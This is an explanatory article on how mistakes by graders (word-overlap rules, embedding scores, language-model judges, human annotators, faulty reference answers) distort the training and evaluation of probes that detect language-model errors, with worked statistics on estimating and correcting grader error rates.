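# How grading errors in correctness labels affect probes that detect language model mistakes

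## Error-detecting probes and the labels they learn from

An error-detecting probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that uses the numbers a language model computes while answering a question to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. Researchers fit the probe to a few thousand answers that a grader has labeled right or wrong. The grader may be a string-matching rule, a second language model or a person. Graders make mistakes, which affect both the fitted probe and the test used to evaluate it.

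### What a probe reads, and why

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for that token, called its activation at that layer, and the next layer takes this vector as input. OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model used in early work on probes, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. A 20-token answer therefore produces 640 activations, and a probe usually reads only one of them.

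Researchers call these errors hallucinations, but they don't agree on a definition. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) applies the word to any error, from factual mistakes to failures of common sense. Other work uses it for unsupported answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso et al., 2025), which looks for made-up entities in long texts, counts an entity as hallucinated even when the checker found too little information to decide. The two definitions give different labels when an answer is true but the reference text does not contain it. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) shows that graders which in effect require faithfulness to the reference mostly err by marking factually correct answers as hallucinated. Whether a label is a mistake therefore depends on what its designers meant by "wrong".

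This line of work begins with Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They argue that a model's activations should reveal errors in its own writing, because to predict what comes next it needs some internal trace of whether the last sentence was true. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a likely continuation is that people once believed this; after the true version, the text is more likely to move on to other planets. The model can still write falsehoods despite this trace, because it writes one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. Once a sentence begins "Pluto is the smallest", there are few true ways to finish it, and GPT-4 finished it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

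Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They used 6,084 statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, training the network on five topics and testing it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the labels were close to perfect because the statements came from tables. For example, a true statement gave hydrogen's atomic number, and a false one replaced it with another element's. When the model writes its own sentences, someone has to check them. Three people checked 245 such sentences by web search and agreed on almost 98% of judgements. Even so, all three marked as false a sentence giving Lima one hour of sunshine a day, which Azaria and Mitchell concede is true in winter.

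### From questions to a working probe

In nearly all later work, the model writes its own answers. Researchers usually start with a set of questions that have reference answers. Orgad and colleagues used ten such sets, including TriviaQA, from which they drew 10,000 trivia questions for training and 10,000 for testing. The model answers each question, and the researchers store its activations.

They then have to pick a layer and a token. Earlier probes mostly read the last token of the answer or question. Orgad and colleagues instead read the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". On TriviaQA with the model Mistral-7b-instruct, this raised the probe's score (an AUROC, explained shortly) from 0.71 at the last token to 0.85.

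Next, the grader marks each answer. For most datasets, Orgad and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. They checked the results by hand and found this matching rule accurate in almost all cases. But it rejected correct answers on one dataset, so they used a language model to grade that one instead. They also dropped answers in which the model being studied declined to respond.

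The labelled activations are now training data for the classifier. The standard choice is logistic regression,

p = σ(w·x + b),

where x is the activation, w a vector of weights of the same length, b a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. Writing y = 1 for a wrong answer and y = 0 for a right one, training looks for the w and b that make the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] as small as possible, which punishes confident predictions on the wrong side. With thousands of weights and perhaps only thousands of answers, a probe can partly memorise its training set, so most researchers add a penalty on large weights or shorten the vector first. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, cut the gap between training and test AUROC from between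 0.087 and 0.202 to about 0.01 in this way. Memorising matters more when some labels are false. Azaria and Mitchell once shuffled their labels at random, and their network still matched 62.5% of the meaningless labels it had trained on.

A simpler probe needs no optimisation. The difference-of-means probe takes the average activation of the answers labelled wrong, subtracts the average of those labelled right, and uses the result as its direction:

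w = μ(wrong) − μ(right).

An answer's score is again w·x. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced the difference-of-means probe as "mass-mean probing" (with the opposite sign, true minus false) because of a weakness in logistic regression. Suppose truth lies along one direction in activation space and an unrelated feature lies along another, and the two are not at right angles. Logistic regression then tilts its direction to cancel the interference from that feature. This helps it classify the training data, but its direction matches the truth direction less closely. In their larger models the two probes classified about equally well, but when Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations to make a model treat false statements as true, the difference of means had the stronger effect in seven of eight conditions.

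Either probe outputs a score, and raising an alarm requires a threshold on that score. For a probability, the obvious threshold of 0.5 often works poorly. Azaria and Mitchell's network, which estimates the probability that a sentence is true, classified about 70% of the language model's own sentences as true at that threshold, though only 48.6% were. Choosing the threshold on a held-out 30% of the sentences and testing on the rest raised accuracy at one layer from 64% to 71%.

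Most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to avoid tying the result to one threshold. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly drawn wrong answer a higher score than a randomly drawn right one. A test set with 300 wrong and 700 right answers contains 210,000 such pairs, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 puts 178,500 of them in the correct order. Random guessing gives 0.5. A probe that ranks answers well can still flag errors poorly at a given threshold. The best single probe of Rathmayr and colleagues had a higher AUROC than a text-based detector, 0.894 to 0.864, but a lower F1 at the fixed threshold of 0.5. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged.

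### Where probes stand in 2026

Probes can score very high on the data they were trained on. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000 for chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on candidate answers supplied by the benchmarks. Answers that the models write themselves are harder to classify. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tested plain linear probes on three sizes of Qwen3 and got about 0.76 on trivia. Their other results ranged from 0.51 on medical questions to 0.82 on school mathematics. For single claims inside long texts, Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, report 0.73 for a model of 3 billion parameters and 0.76 for one of 405 billion.

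Probes are still weakest on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two of their datasets and tested them on the third, scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. Orgad and colleagues had earlier found that probes tested on a different task from the one they were trained on rarely did better than the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

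The model's output probabilities are a serious alternative to probes, and they require no extra computation. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found that a simple confidence score beat the probe in all five of their models with 410 million parameters or more; for Qwen2.5-7B the AUROCs were 0.752 and 0.671. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) reports a similar result for errors in calls to external tools, where output uncertainty beat the probe in all four settings for a 7-billion-parameter model. Orgad and colleagues found the reverse on TriviaQA, with 0.85 for the probe and 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. The disagreement may be partly because Roy and colleagues probed only the first few positions of the answer and trained on just 500 questions. Unlike a confidence score,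 a probe can flag a likely error before the model has written anything.

It is also unclear what the probes detect. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted one model's errors from another model's activations on the same question, and mostly did as well as with the model's own activations. A model's own activations helped only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, by about 5% on factual questions and not at all in mathematics. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked models whether they believed their own answers and examined the cases where they were wrong about this. A difference-of-means probe fitted to correctness labels on one subject and tested on another followed the model's opinion rather than the facts in all eight comparisons. These cases were selected because the opinion and the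 facts conflicted, and in ordinary use the two usually agree.

Some of the probes' success may come from the labels themselves. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) built a logic task whose labels are exact by construction. A tiny model answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, half of them wrongly, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, so the activations did contain real information. But when models wrote free answers that were graded by a rule of thumb, ten features of the visible text did at least as well as the probes, and the grading rule itself created apparent probe signal. Few papers check for this effect. Han and colleagues, for example, state that they treat their automatic fact-checker "as an oracle".

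### True labels, noisy labels and two kinds of noise

To follow a grader's mistakes one has to keep two labels apart. The true label y is 1 if the answer is in fact wrong. The noisy label ỹ is 1 if the grader marks it wrong, and in practice ỹ is what goes into the training formula in place of y. Two rates describe the grader:

- the miss rate m, the share of wrong answers that it marks right;
- the false-alarm rate f, the share of right answers that it marks wrong.

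If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a grader with a miss rate of m = 0.10 and a false-alarm rate of f = 0.20 misses 30 of the wrong answers and marks 140 of the 700 right ones as wrong.

| | Grader marks wrong (ỹ = 1) | Grader marks right (ỹ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fact wrong (y = 1) | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| In fact right (y = 0) | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

Anyone training a probe sees only the bottom row, which puts the number of errors at 410 instead of 300. Two values measure how reliable each label is. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of answers labelled "wrong" that are wrong, which is 270/410, or 0.659. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share labelled "right" that are right, which is 560/590, or 0.949. Although the grader labels 83% of all answers correctly, about a third of the answers it labels "wrong" are correct.

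Unlike m and f, these two reliabilities change with the share of wrong answers. If the same grader checks 1,000 answers from a better model that makes only 100 errors, it labels 270 of them as wrong, and only 90 of those are actually wrong. PPV drops to 0.333.

Real graders' errors can be just as one-sided, even at lower error rates. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, a 2026 paper on hallucination detectors, the judge GPT-5 mini accepted 4 of the 873 answers that people had marked wrong and rejected 83 of the 980 that people had marked right.

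The rates do not determine which answers the grader gets wrong. Under random noise, which statisticians call class-conditional, the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. The grader accepts each wrong answer with the same probability m and rejects each right answer with the same probability f. Under systematic, or instance-dependent, noise, the chance also varies with other features of the question or answer, such as its length or phrasing. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes training labels with both kinds of noise. One set has 15% of its labels flipped at random. Others include judgements from human annotators who disagreed with the final verdict, which makes the noise systematic because people tend to disagree more about some answers than others.

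The two can produce the same table. Suppose half of the 700 right answers are long, and the grader rejects 40% of the long ones and none of the short ones. That makes 140 false alarms, with the same f (0.20) and four counts, but all the false alarms are on long answers.

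## How graders go wrong, and how often

Most graders check whether the model's answer matches a reference answer. They can misjudge the match, and sometimes the reference itself is wrong. A grader without a reference has to rely on its own knowledge or a web search.

Researchers usually check a grader by having people mark the same answers and counting how often the two agree. The raw count can mislead. If 90% of a model's answers are wrong, a grader that marks everything wrong will agree with a careful person 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

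κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Here p is the share of answers on which the two markers agree, and c, the chance level, is the share on which they would agree if each kept its number of "wrong" labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The grader in the table above, which marks 410 of 1,000 answers wrong when only 300 are, matches the true labels on 83% of them. The chance level is 0.41 × 0.30 + 0.59 × 0.70 = 0.536, so the grader's kappa is (0.830 − 0.536)/(1 − 0.536), or 0.63. Kappa doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms, so two graders with the same kappa can err in opposite directions.

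### Word overlap

The simplest graders count shared words. ROUGE, a family of measures designed for summaries, is still common in work on detecting errors. Its variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Dividing the sequence's length by the number of words in the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Researchers mark an answer as right if its score reaches a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5. SQuAD F1, named after a set of reading comprehension questions, ignores word order and uses the highest score if there are several references.

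The most frequent mistake is marking a correct answer wrong because it is long. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how ROUGE distorts research on hallucination detectors, gives an example. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813". One word in twelve matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, which fails at either cut-off. In general, an answer of n words that contains all of a k-word reference scores 2k/(n + k). With a one-word reference, any answer longer than five words scores below 0.3.

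Synonyms also cause false alarms. On a question about what a topographic map shows, the reference is "Relief", so the answer "Elevation" scores zero. ROUGE can also miss errors. A model answered that a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had "23 episodes", when the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words matched, so the wrong answer scored 0.5 and passed.

Graders reject correct answers far more often than they accept wrong ones. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 accepted 7.8% of a Mistral model's answers, while GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, accepted 39.0%. If the judge is correct, ROUGE rejected at least four in five correct answers. Putting five short sample answers in the prompt narrowed the gap to 20.9% against 35.8%, probably because the model copied their format. ROUGE accepted more answers than the judge in only one of twelve combinations of model,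 question set and prompt.

*The Illusion of Progress* also reports that three people marked 200 of the Mistral answers. They agreed with 40.1% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels and 73.6% of the judge's; these percentages are the two graders' PPVs. Each grader caught 95.7% of the wrong answers, so they differed almost entirely in how often they labelled correct answers wrong. (One passage of the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to misses, which contradicts the paper's own table and abstract.) The researchers deliberately picked answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so neither PPV applies to a random sample. Many answers in a random sample would be easy for both graders, and both PPVs would probably be higher.

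In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) give a better guide to typical performance. They drew 450 questions at random, 150 from each of three question sets, and had Qwen2.5-7B answer each in a brief but complete sentence. Four people marked every answer. The table gives each grader's lowest and highest kappa with the four people.

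| Grader | Cut-off | Kappa with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| SQuAD F1 | 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | 0 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | none | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another annotator | none | 0.83–0.86 |

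The zero for ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.5, which several earlier papers had used, is the result for a grader that marks almost every answer as wrong. ROUGE-L does this at 0.5 because full sentences almost never score that high against a reference of one or two words. Its miss rate is therefore near 0 and its false-alarm rate near 1.

Lowering the cut-off helps on some datasets and hurts on others. On TriviaQA, ROUGE-L had a kappa of 0.41 to 0.47 at a cut-off of 0.1 and below 0.10 at 0.3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, kappa was 0.10 to 0.13 at the lower cut-off and 0.38 to 0.48 at the higher. Finding the right cut-off for a new dataset requires human labels.

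The only word-overlap rule that did well was recall with a cut-off of 1.0, which accepts an answer if it contains every word of the reference in order. Extra words don't count against the answer, so the *Pride and Prejudice* sentence passes. But the rule can be too lenient, because it also accepts an answer that lists several candidates if one of them is correct.

### Embedding similarity

Embedding-based graders are meant to compare meanings. They use a small language model to turn words or whole texts into vectors, then measure the angle between them. BERTScore matches each word in the answer to the most similar word in the reference, does the same in reverse, and averages the similarities. SentenceBERT computes one vector for the whole answer and one for the whole reference, then compares them.

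In practice this has not helped much. Santilli and colleagues chose the BERTScore cut-off that agreed best with their annotators, but BERTScore still did worse than ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3. They took SentenceBERT's cut-off of 0.9 from an earlier paper, but its scores in their plots reach only about 0.7, which explains the zero at that cut-off.

At such cut-offs, false alarms outnumber misses. *The Illusion of Progress* compared BERTScore with the labels of its GPT-4o mini judge. For the Mistral model, BERTScore flagged 99% of the answers that the judge called wrong, but the judge had accepted 41% of the answers that BERTScore flagged. Misses would become more of a problem at a lower cut-off. For example, the vectors for "23 episodes" and "24 episodes" are likely to be very close, so an embedding grader lenient enough to accept "elevation" for "relief" would probably also accept the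 wrong episode count.

### Language model judges with a reference

A language model judge receives a prompt with the question, the reference and the answer, often with a few graded examples, and returns a verdict. The judge in the table above agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to check whether one text is consistent with another, did about as well, so grading short answers well doesn't require a large model.

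Some prompts let the judge give refusals a third verdict. How researchers then treat those refusals can matter more than the judge's accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as wrong, whereas Orgad and colleagues dropped them. With sample answers in its prompt, a Llama model declined to answer 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions, so this choice affects 22% of the labels there.

When a judge with a reference does err, it more often rejects a right answer than accepts a wrong one. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with those of human raters:

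| | Humans: right | Humans: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The false-alarm rate is 10.8/72.0, or 0.15, and the miss rate is 0.9/28.0, or 0.03. Although agreement is 88.3%, more than a quarter of the "wrong" labels are false. The typical false alarm is an answer that is consistent with the official one but less specific. An example would be answering the question about *Pride and Prejudice* with "In the early nineteenth century". GPT-5 mini's errors in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* were also mostly false alarms.

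*ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, found a milder version of this. People marked 3,313 list items produced by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen model. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with them on 92.8% of items (kappa 0.793) and scored all three models slightly lower than people did. ROUGE reached 0.735 on the same items, far above its results on full sentences. List items are usually short, which removes most of the length problem.

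Graders don't always lean towards false alarms, however. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten current models mark Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They tested each model with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judges. Average accuracy was 96.5% and barely depended on the design, but the direction of the errors did depend on it. Replacing a minimal prompt with a detailed one lowered the share of errors that were misses by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points. More reasoning made no difference. Two research groups could therefore use equally accurate judges and train their probes on labels with opposite biases.

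The 96.5% probably overestimates accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth for the 553 of 600 answers on which at least 90% of the judges agreed, and resolved only the other 47 by hand. If nearly all the judges made the same mistake, it would therefore count as correct. According to a survey that Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite, fewer than 8% of papers that use a language model to judge generated text check its verdicts against human judgments.

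### Judges without a reference

Without a reference answer, a judge's errors shift towards missing wrong answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that such judges tend to give credit for wrong answers. This makes sense, because a judge without the season's episode count can only go by whether "23 episodes" sounds plausible. Models trained on similar text are also likely to have learned the same false claims, and then the judge will approve the answering model's error.

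A grader given background text instead of a reference answer may still judge correctness poorly. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, GPT-5.4 scored answers from 0 to 2, given the retrieved policy text. Its correctness scores averaged 1.44, against 1.24 from human raters, and its kappa with them was only 0.144. It was better at judging whether answers stuck to the retrieved text, where the averages nearly matched and kappa was 0.400.

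### Judges with web search

Long texts rarely come with a reference answer, but a judge can look up their claims instead. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet a search tool and had it pick out names, dates, places, quantities and citations from each text. They told it to ignore small technicalities but to be sceptical of obscure claims. It labelled each item "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two both count as hallucinated, so a genuine citation that the search fails to find is wrongly counted as a hallucination.

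The judge can also flag claims that are not in the text it is checking. For example, it might flag the figure in a claim that Accel Partners invested $5 million in Facebook in 2005, when the text never mentions Accel Partners. Obeso and colleagues remove such cases by discarding any flagged phrase that they cannot find word for word in the text. This check does not catch wrong verdicts about phrases that are in the text.

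In one of several checks on the remaining labels, a person searched the web for 50 randomly chosen phrases without seeing the judge's labels, and reached the same label for 84% of them. With so few phrases, the true agreement rate could easily be from about 71% to 92%. The check also doesn't measure errors that the judge never picked out.

To count the judge's mistakes, the researchers tested it on texts with planted errors. A language model rewrote Wikipedia passages as conversation, and a second step inserted false dates, numbers and attributions at recorded places. In 100 such texts, the judge found 729 of 904 planted errors, a miss rate of 0.19, and flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities it checked, a false-alarm rate of 0.16. The rates are similar, but most entities in an ordinary text are correct, so false alarms will usually outnumber misses. If 200 of 1,000 entities were false, the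 judge would miss about 39 of them and wrongly flag about 126 others. The paper acknowledges that facts from Wikipedia are easier to verify than most, so the real error rates may be higher.

The judge correctly labelled every planted error it picked out. The 175 errors it missed were all phrases it did not pick out. The probe trains on single tokens, and tokens outside the picked-out phrases count as correct, with a tenth of the weight of tokens inside them. A missed error therefore does less damage in training than a false alarm of the same length.

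Labels can also be wrong for part of a phrase. If a text says someone was "born in 2002" and only the year is wrong, every token in the phrase gets the label "hallucinated". The judge sometimes marked whole clauses, such as one stating that the US Senate never ratified a treaty because of Senator Henry Jackson's opposition. The senator is real, but his name gets the same label as the rest of the clause.

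In another check, Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test texts, and the probes' AUROC rose by about 0.01. This small change suggests that the choice of judge matters little, but the two judges come from the same company and may well make the same mistakes.

### Human annotators

All these comparisons use human labels as the standard, but human annotators also disagree. In the study by Santilli and colleagues, kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.83 to 0.86 overall but fell as low as 0.60 on SimpleQA. A small model probably gets few of those questions right, and kappa drops quickly when one label is rare, so a handful of disagreements might explain the low figure. Kappa was 0.799 in *The Illusion of Progress* and 0.88 in *Beyond Case Law*, where the annotators were two of the paper's authors, who had the official answers and the relevant legal documents.

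High agreement doesn't show that the labels are true. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to decide only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge or looking anything up. If the reference was false, a careful annotator had to reject a true answer. A judge using the same reference will reject it too, and their shared mistake counts as agreement when kappa is calculated.

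Annotators who check the facts themselves can also make the same mistake. Azaria and Mitchell's three annotators all rejected the sentence about winter sunshine in Lima, which was a false alarm. It is hard to tell whether people generally produce more false alarms or more misses, because most studies report only how much annotators agree.

### Wrong reference answers

Some reference answers are wrong, and others go out of date, such as the number of seasons of a television series that is still running. Others are incomplete, for example listing only two of many acceptable answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that averaging several judges cannot fix this, because they all mark down the same unlisted answers.

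*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent audit. Physicists went through six sets of physics questions and sorted 308 apparent model errors by cause. Only 19 were real errors by the model. In 95 cases the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in 194 the question or its reference answer was defective.

| Question set | Defective question or reference | Grader error | Model error |
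|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | not known | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not known | 2 |

Grader errors occur mostly in PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules to compare formulas. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the reference is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the rule scored the answer zero because the two are written differently. The sets with language model judges had few grader errors, and their main problem was the references and questions. For example, a CritPt question asked for the energy of a model magnet without stating which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a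 factor of four.

For the first four sets, the auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and a strong model fails most consistently on broken questions. The 94% figure therefore doesn't apply to all "wrong" labels in physics. Weaker models make more real errors, so a larger share of their "wrong" labels will be true. Even so, the auditors removed 86 of the 202 physics questions (43%) from Humanity's Last Exam as defective, without having checked the questions that the model got right. The model scored 78.7% on the remaining questions, up from 47.3% on the full set. Ansari and colleagues also cite a July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which judged about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were accurate, but they graded against reference answers from this same exam.

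Even specialists who write new questions in their own field make such mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. It avoided language model judges as an extra source of error and rewrote the questions so that every answer was a number. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. It first seemed to have failed several more, but the experts rechecked those questions and found that their own solutions contained subtle errors and the model had been right each time.

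Such mistakes matter more for better models. Chandra and colleagues don't give the number of faulty reference solutions, but suppose there were four. The first marking would then have shown five failures, four of them false, for a PPV of 0.2. The same four would matter much less for a model that got half the questions wrong.

Both physics studies found almost only false alarms, where a right answer was marked wrong. This is partly because they rechecked rejected answers, and wrong answers that were marked right can only be found among the accepted ones. A grader accepts a wrong answer whenever it matches a wrong reference answer, which can happen if the model saw the faulty solution in training or made the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

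## Estimating a grader's error rates

The error rates in the previous section don't transfer well to other graders or question sets. ROUGE-L's agreement with human annotators, for example, differed several-fold between TriviaQA and SimpleQA at the same cut-off. Anyone training a probe therefore has to estimate m and f for their own grader and questions. The most direct way is to check some of the answers by hand. Researchers can also compare several graders with one another, or compare the grader's labels with the probe's predictions. These two methods don't need hand-checking, but their estimates can be badly wrong when the grader's mistakes follow a pattern.

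### Checking a sample by hand

Researchers estimate a grader's miss rate, m, and false-alarm rate, f, from a random sample of answers. They obtain a gold label for each answer, which is a label that somebody has checked carefully enough to treat as true, and compare it with the grader's label. The grader's miss rate and false-alarm rate in this sample are the estimates.

Suppose someone checks 200 answers like those in the running example. They find 60 wrong answers, 6 of which the grader missed, and 140 right answers, 28 of which it rejected. The estimates are m = 6/60 = 0.10 and f = 28/140 = 0.20. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are 0.05 to 0.20 for m and 0.14 to 0.27 for f.

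Only the wrong answers tell us anything about m, so a good model makes its grader's miss rate hard to measure. If 5% of answers are wrong, 200 checks turn up about ten of them. If the grader missed one of the ten, the interval for m runs from 0.02 to 0.40. To pin m down to within h on either side takes about m(1 − m)(1.96/h)² wrong answers, and dividing by the share of wrong answers gives the number of checks. For h = 0.05 and the error rates of the running example, the numbers are:

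| Share of answers that are wrong | Checks needed for m | Checks needed for f |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 460 | 350 |
| 10% | 1,390 | 270 |
| 5% | 2,780 | 260 |
| 1% | 13,900 | 250 |

Checking only the answers that the grader labelled wrong takes less effort and gives the PPV, but it can't give m, because every miss is among the answers labelled right. With 5% of answers wrong, the grader labels 765 of 1,000 answers right and only 5 of those are wrong, so a person would have to check about 150 of them to find one miss.

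### Correcting the share of wrong answers

With m and f in hand, one can work out how many answers are really wrong. Write π for the true share of wrong answers and s for the share the grader labels wrong. The labels come from wrong answers it catches and right answers it rejects, so

s = (1 − m)π + f(1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

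π = (s − f) / (1 − m − f).

In the running example this is (0.41 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 0.21/0.70 = 0.30, the true share. If m + f = 1, the grader is equally likely to reject right and wrong answers. The denominator is then zero, and the labels carry no information about π.

The formula can also give impossible results. If a grader labels 15% of answers as incorrect and f is assumed to be 0.20, the corrected share is negative. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that no true share could produce these values, so the assumed error rates must be off. Error rates estimated from a small gold sample can be off by chance.

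Their example shows how imprecise the correction is when the condition is rare. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier validation study put the test's miss rate, m, at 0.059 and its false-alarm rate, f, at 0.031. Correcting for these rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the false-alarm rate came from only 32 uninfected people, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from f. The same would hold for a model that rarely errs. Although m is harder to measure, uncertainty in f affects the estimated share of errors more, because f applies to nearly all the answers.

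### How much the correction widens the interval

Ignoring the uncertainty in m and f makes a corrected figure look more precise than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to language model judges and give an interval that includes this uncertainty. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected share is

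[s(1 − s)/n + π²m(1 − m)/a + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/b] / (1 − m − f)²,

where n is the number of answers with only the grader's label, and a and b are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the gold sample. The first term shrinks as the grader labels more answers, which is cheap. The other two shrink only with more gold labels. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for low counts, and in their simulations the resulting 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time.

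The same 200 gold labels can be used in other ways. One is to ignore the grader and take the share of wrong answers among them. Another is prediction-powered inference, in a version called PPI++, which starts from that share and adjusts it:

π = (share wrong in the gold sample) + λ(s in the large set − s in the gold sample).

If the grader marks 45% of the gold sample as wrong but only 41% of the large set, the gold sample probably contains too many wrong answers, so the estimate is lowered. The reduction is the difference between these two rates multiplied by a weight λ, which is chosen to minimize the variance. In the running example, λ is about 0.51, so the estimate drops by 0.02. The table uses standard large-sample formulas to compare the methods for 1,000 answers with only the grader's label and another 200 with both labels.

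| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's labels, uncorrected | 0.41 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen, m and f known exactly | 0.30 | 0.26–0.34 |
| Rogan–Gladen, m and f from 200 gold labels | 0.30 | 0.21–0.39 |
| The 200 gold labels alone | 0.30 | 0.24–0.36 |
| PPI++ | 0.30 | 0.25–0.35 |

The uncorrected labels give the narrowest interval, but it excludes the true value. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than using the gold labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the correction can beat the gold labels alone only if that accuracy is above about 85%, even with unlimited judged answers. They tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set. Predicting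 people's preferences is harder than comparing a short answer with a reference, so many correctness graders should be accurate enough.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest possible variance for yes-or-no labels when the gold labels are a random sample. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with 10% of the votes (under 50 per comparison) as gold labels and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen variance formula divides by the square of 1 − m − f, which was only 0.14 to 0.46 because these judges were poor.

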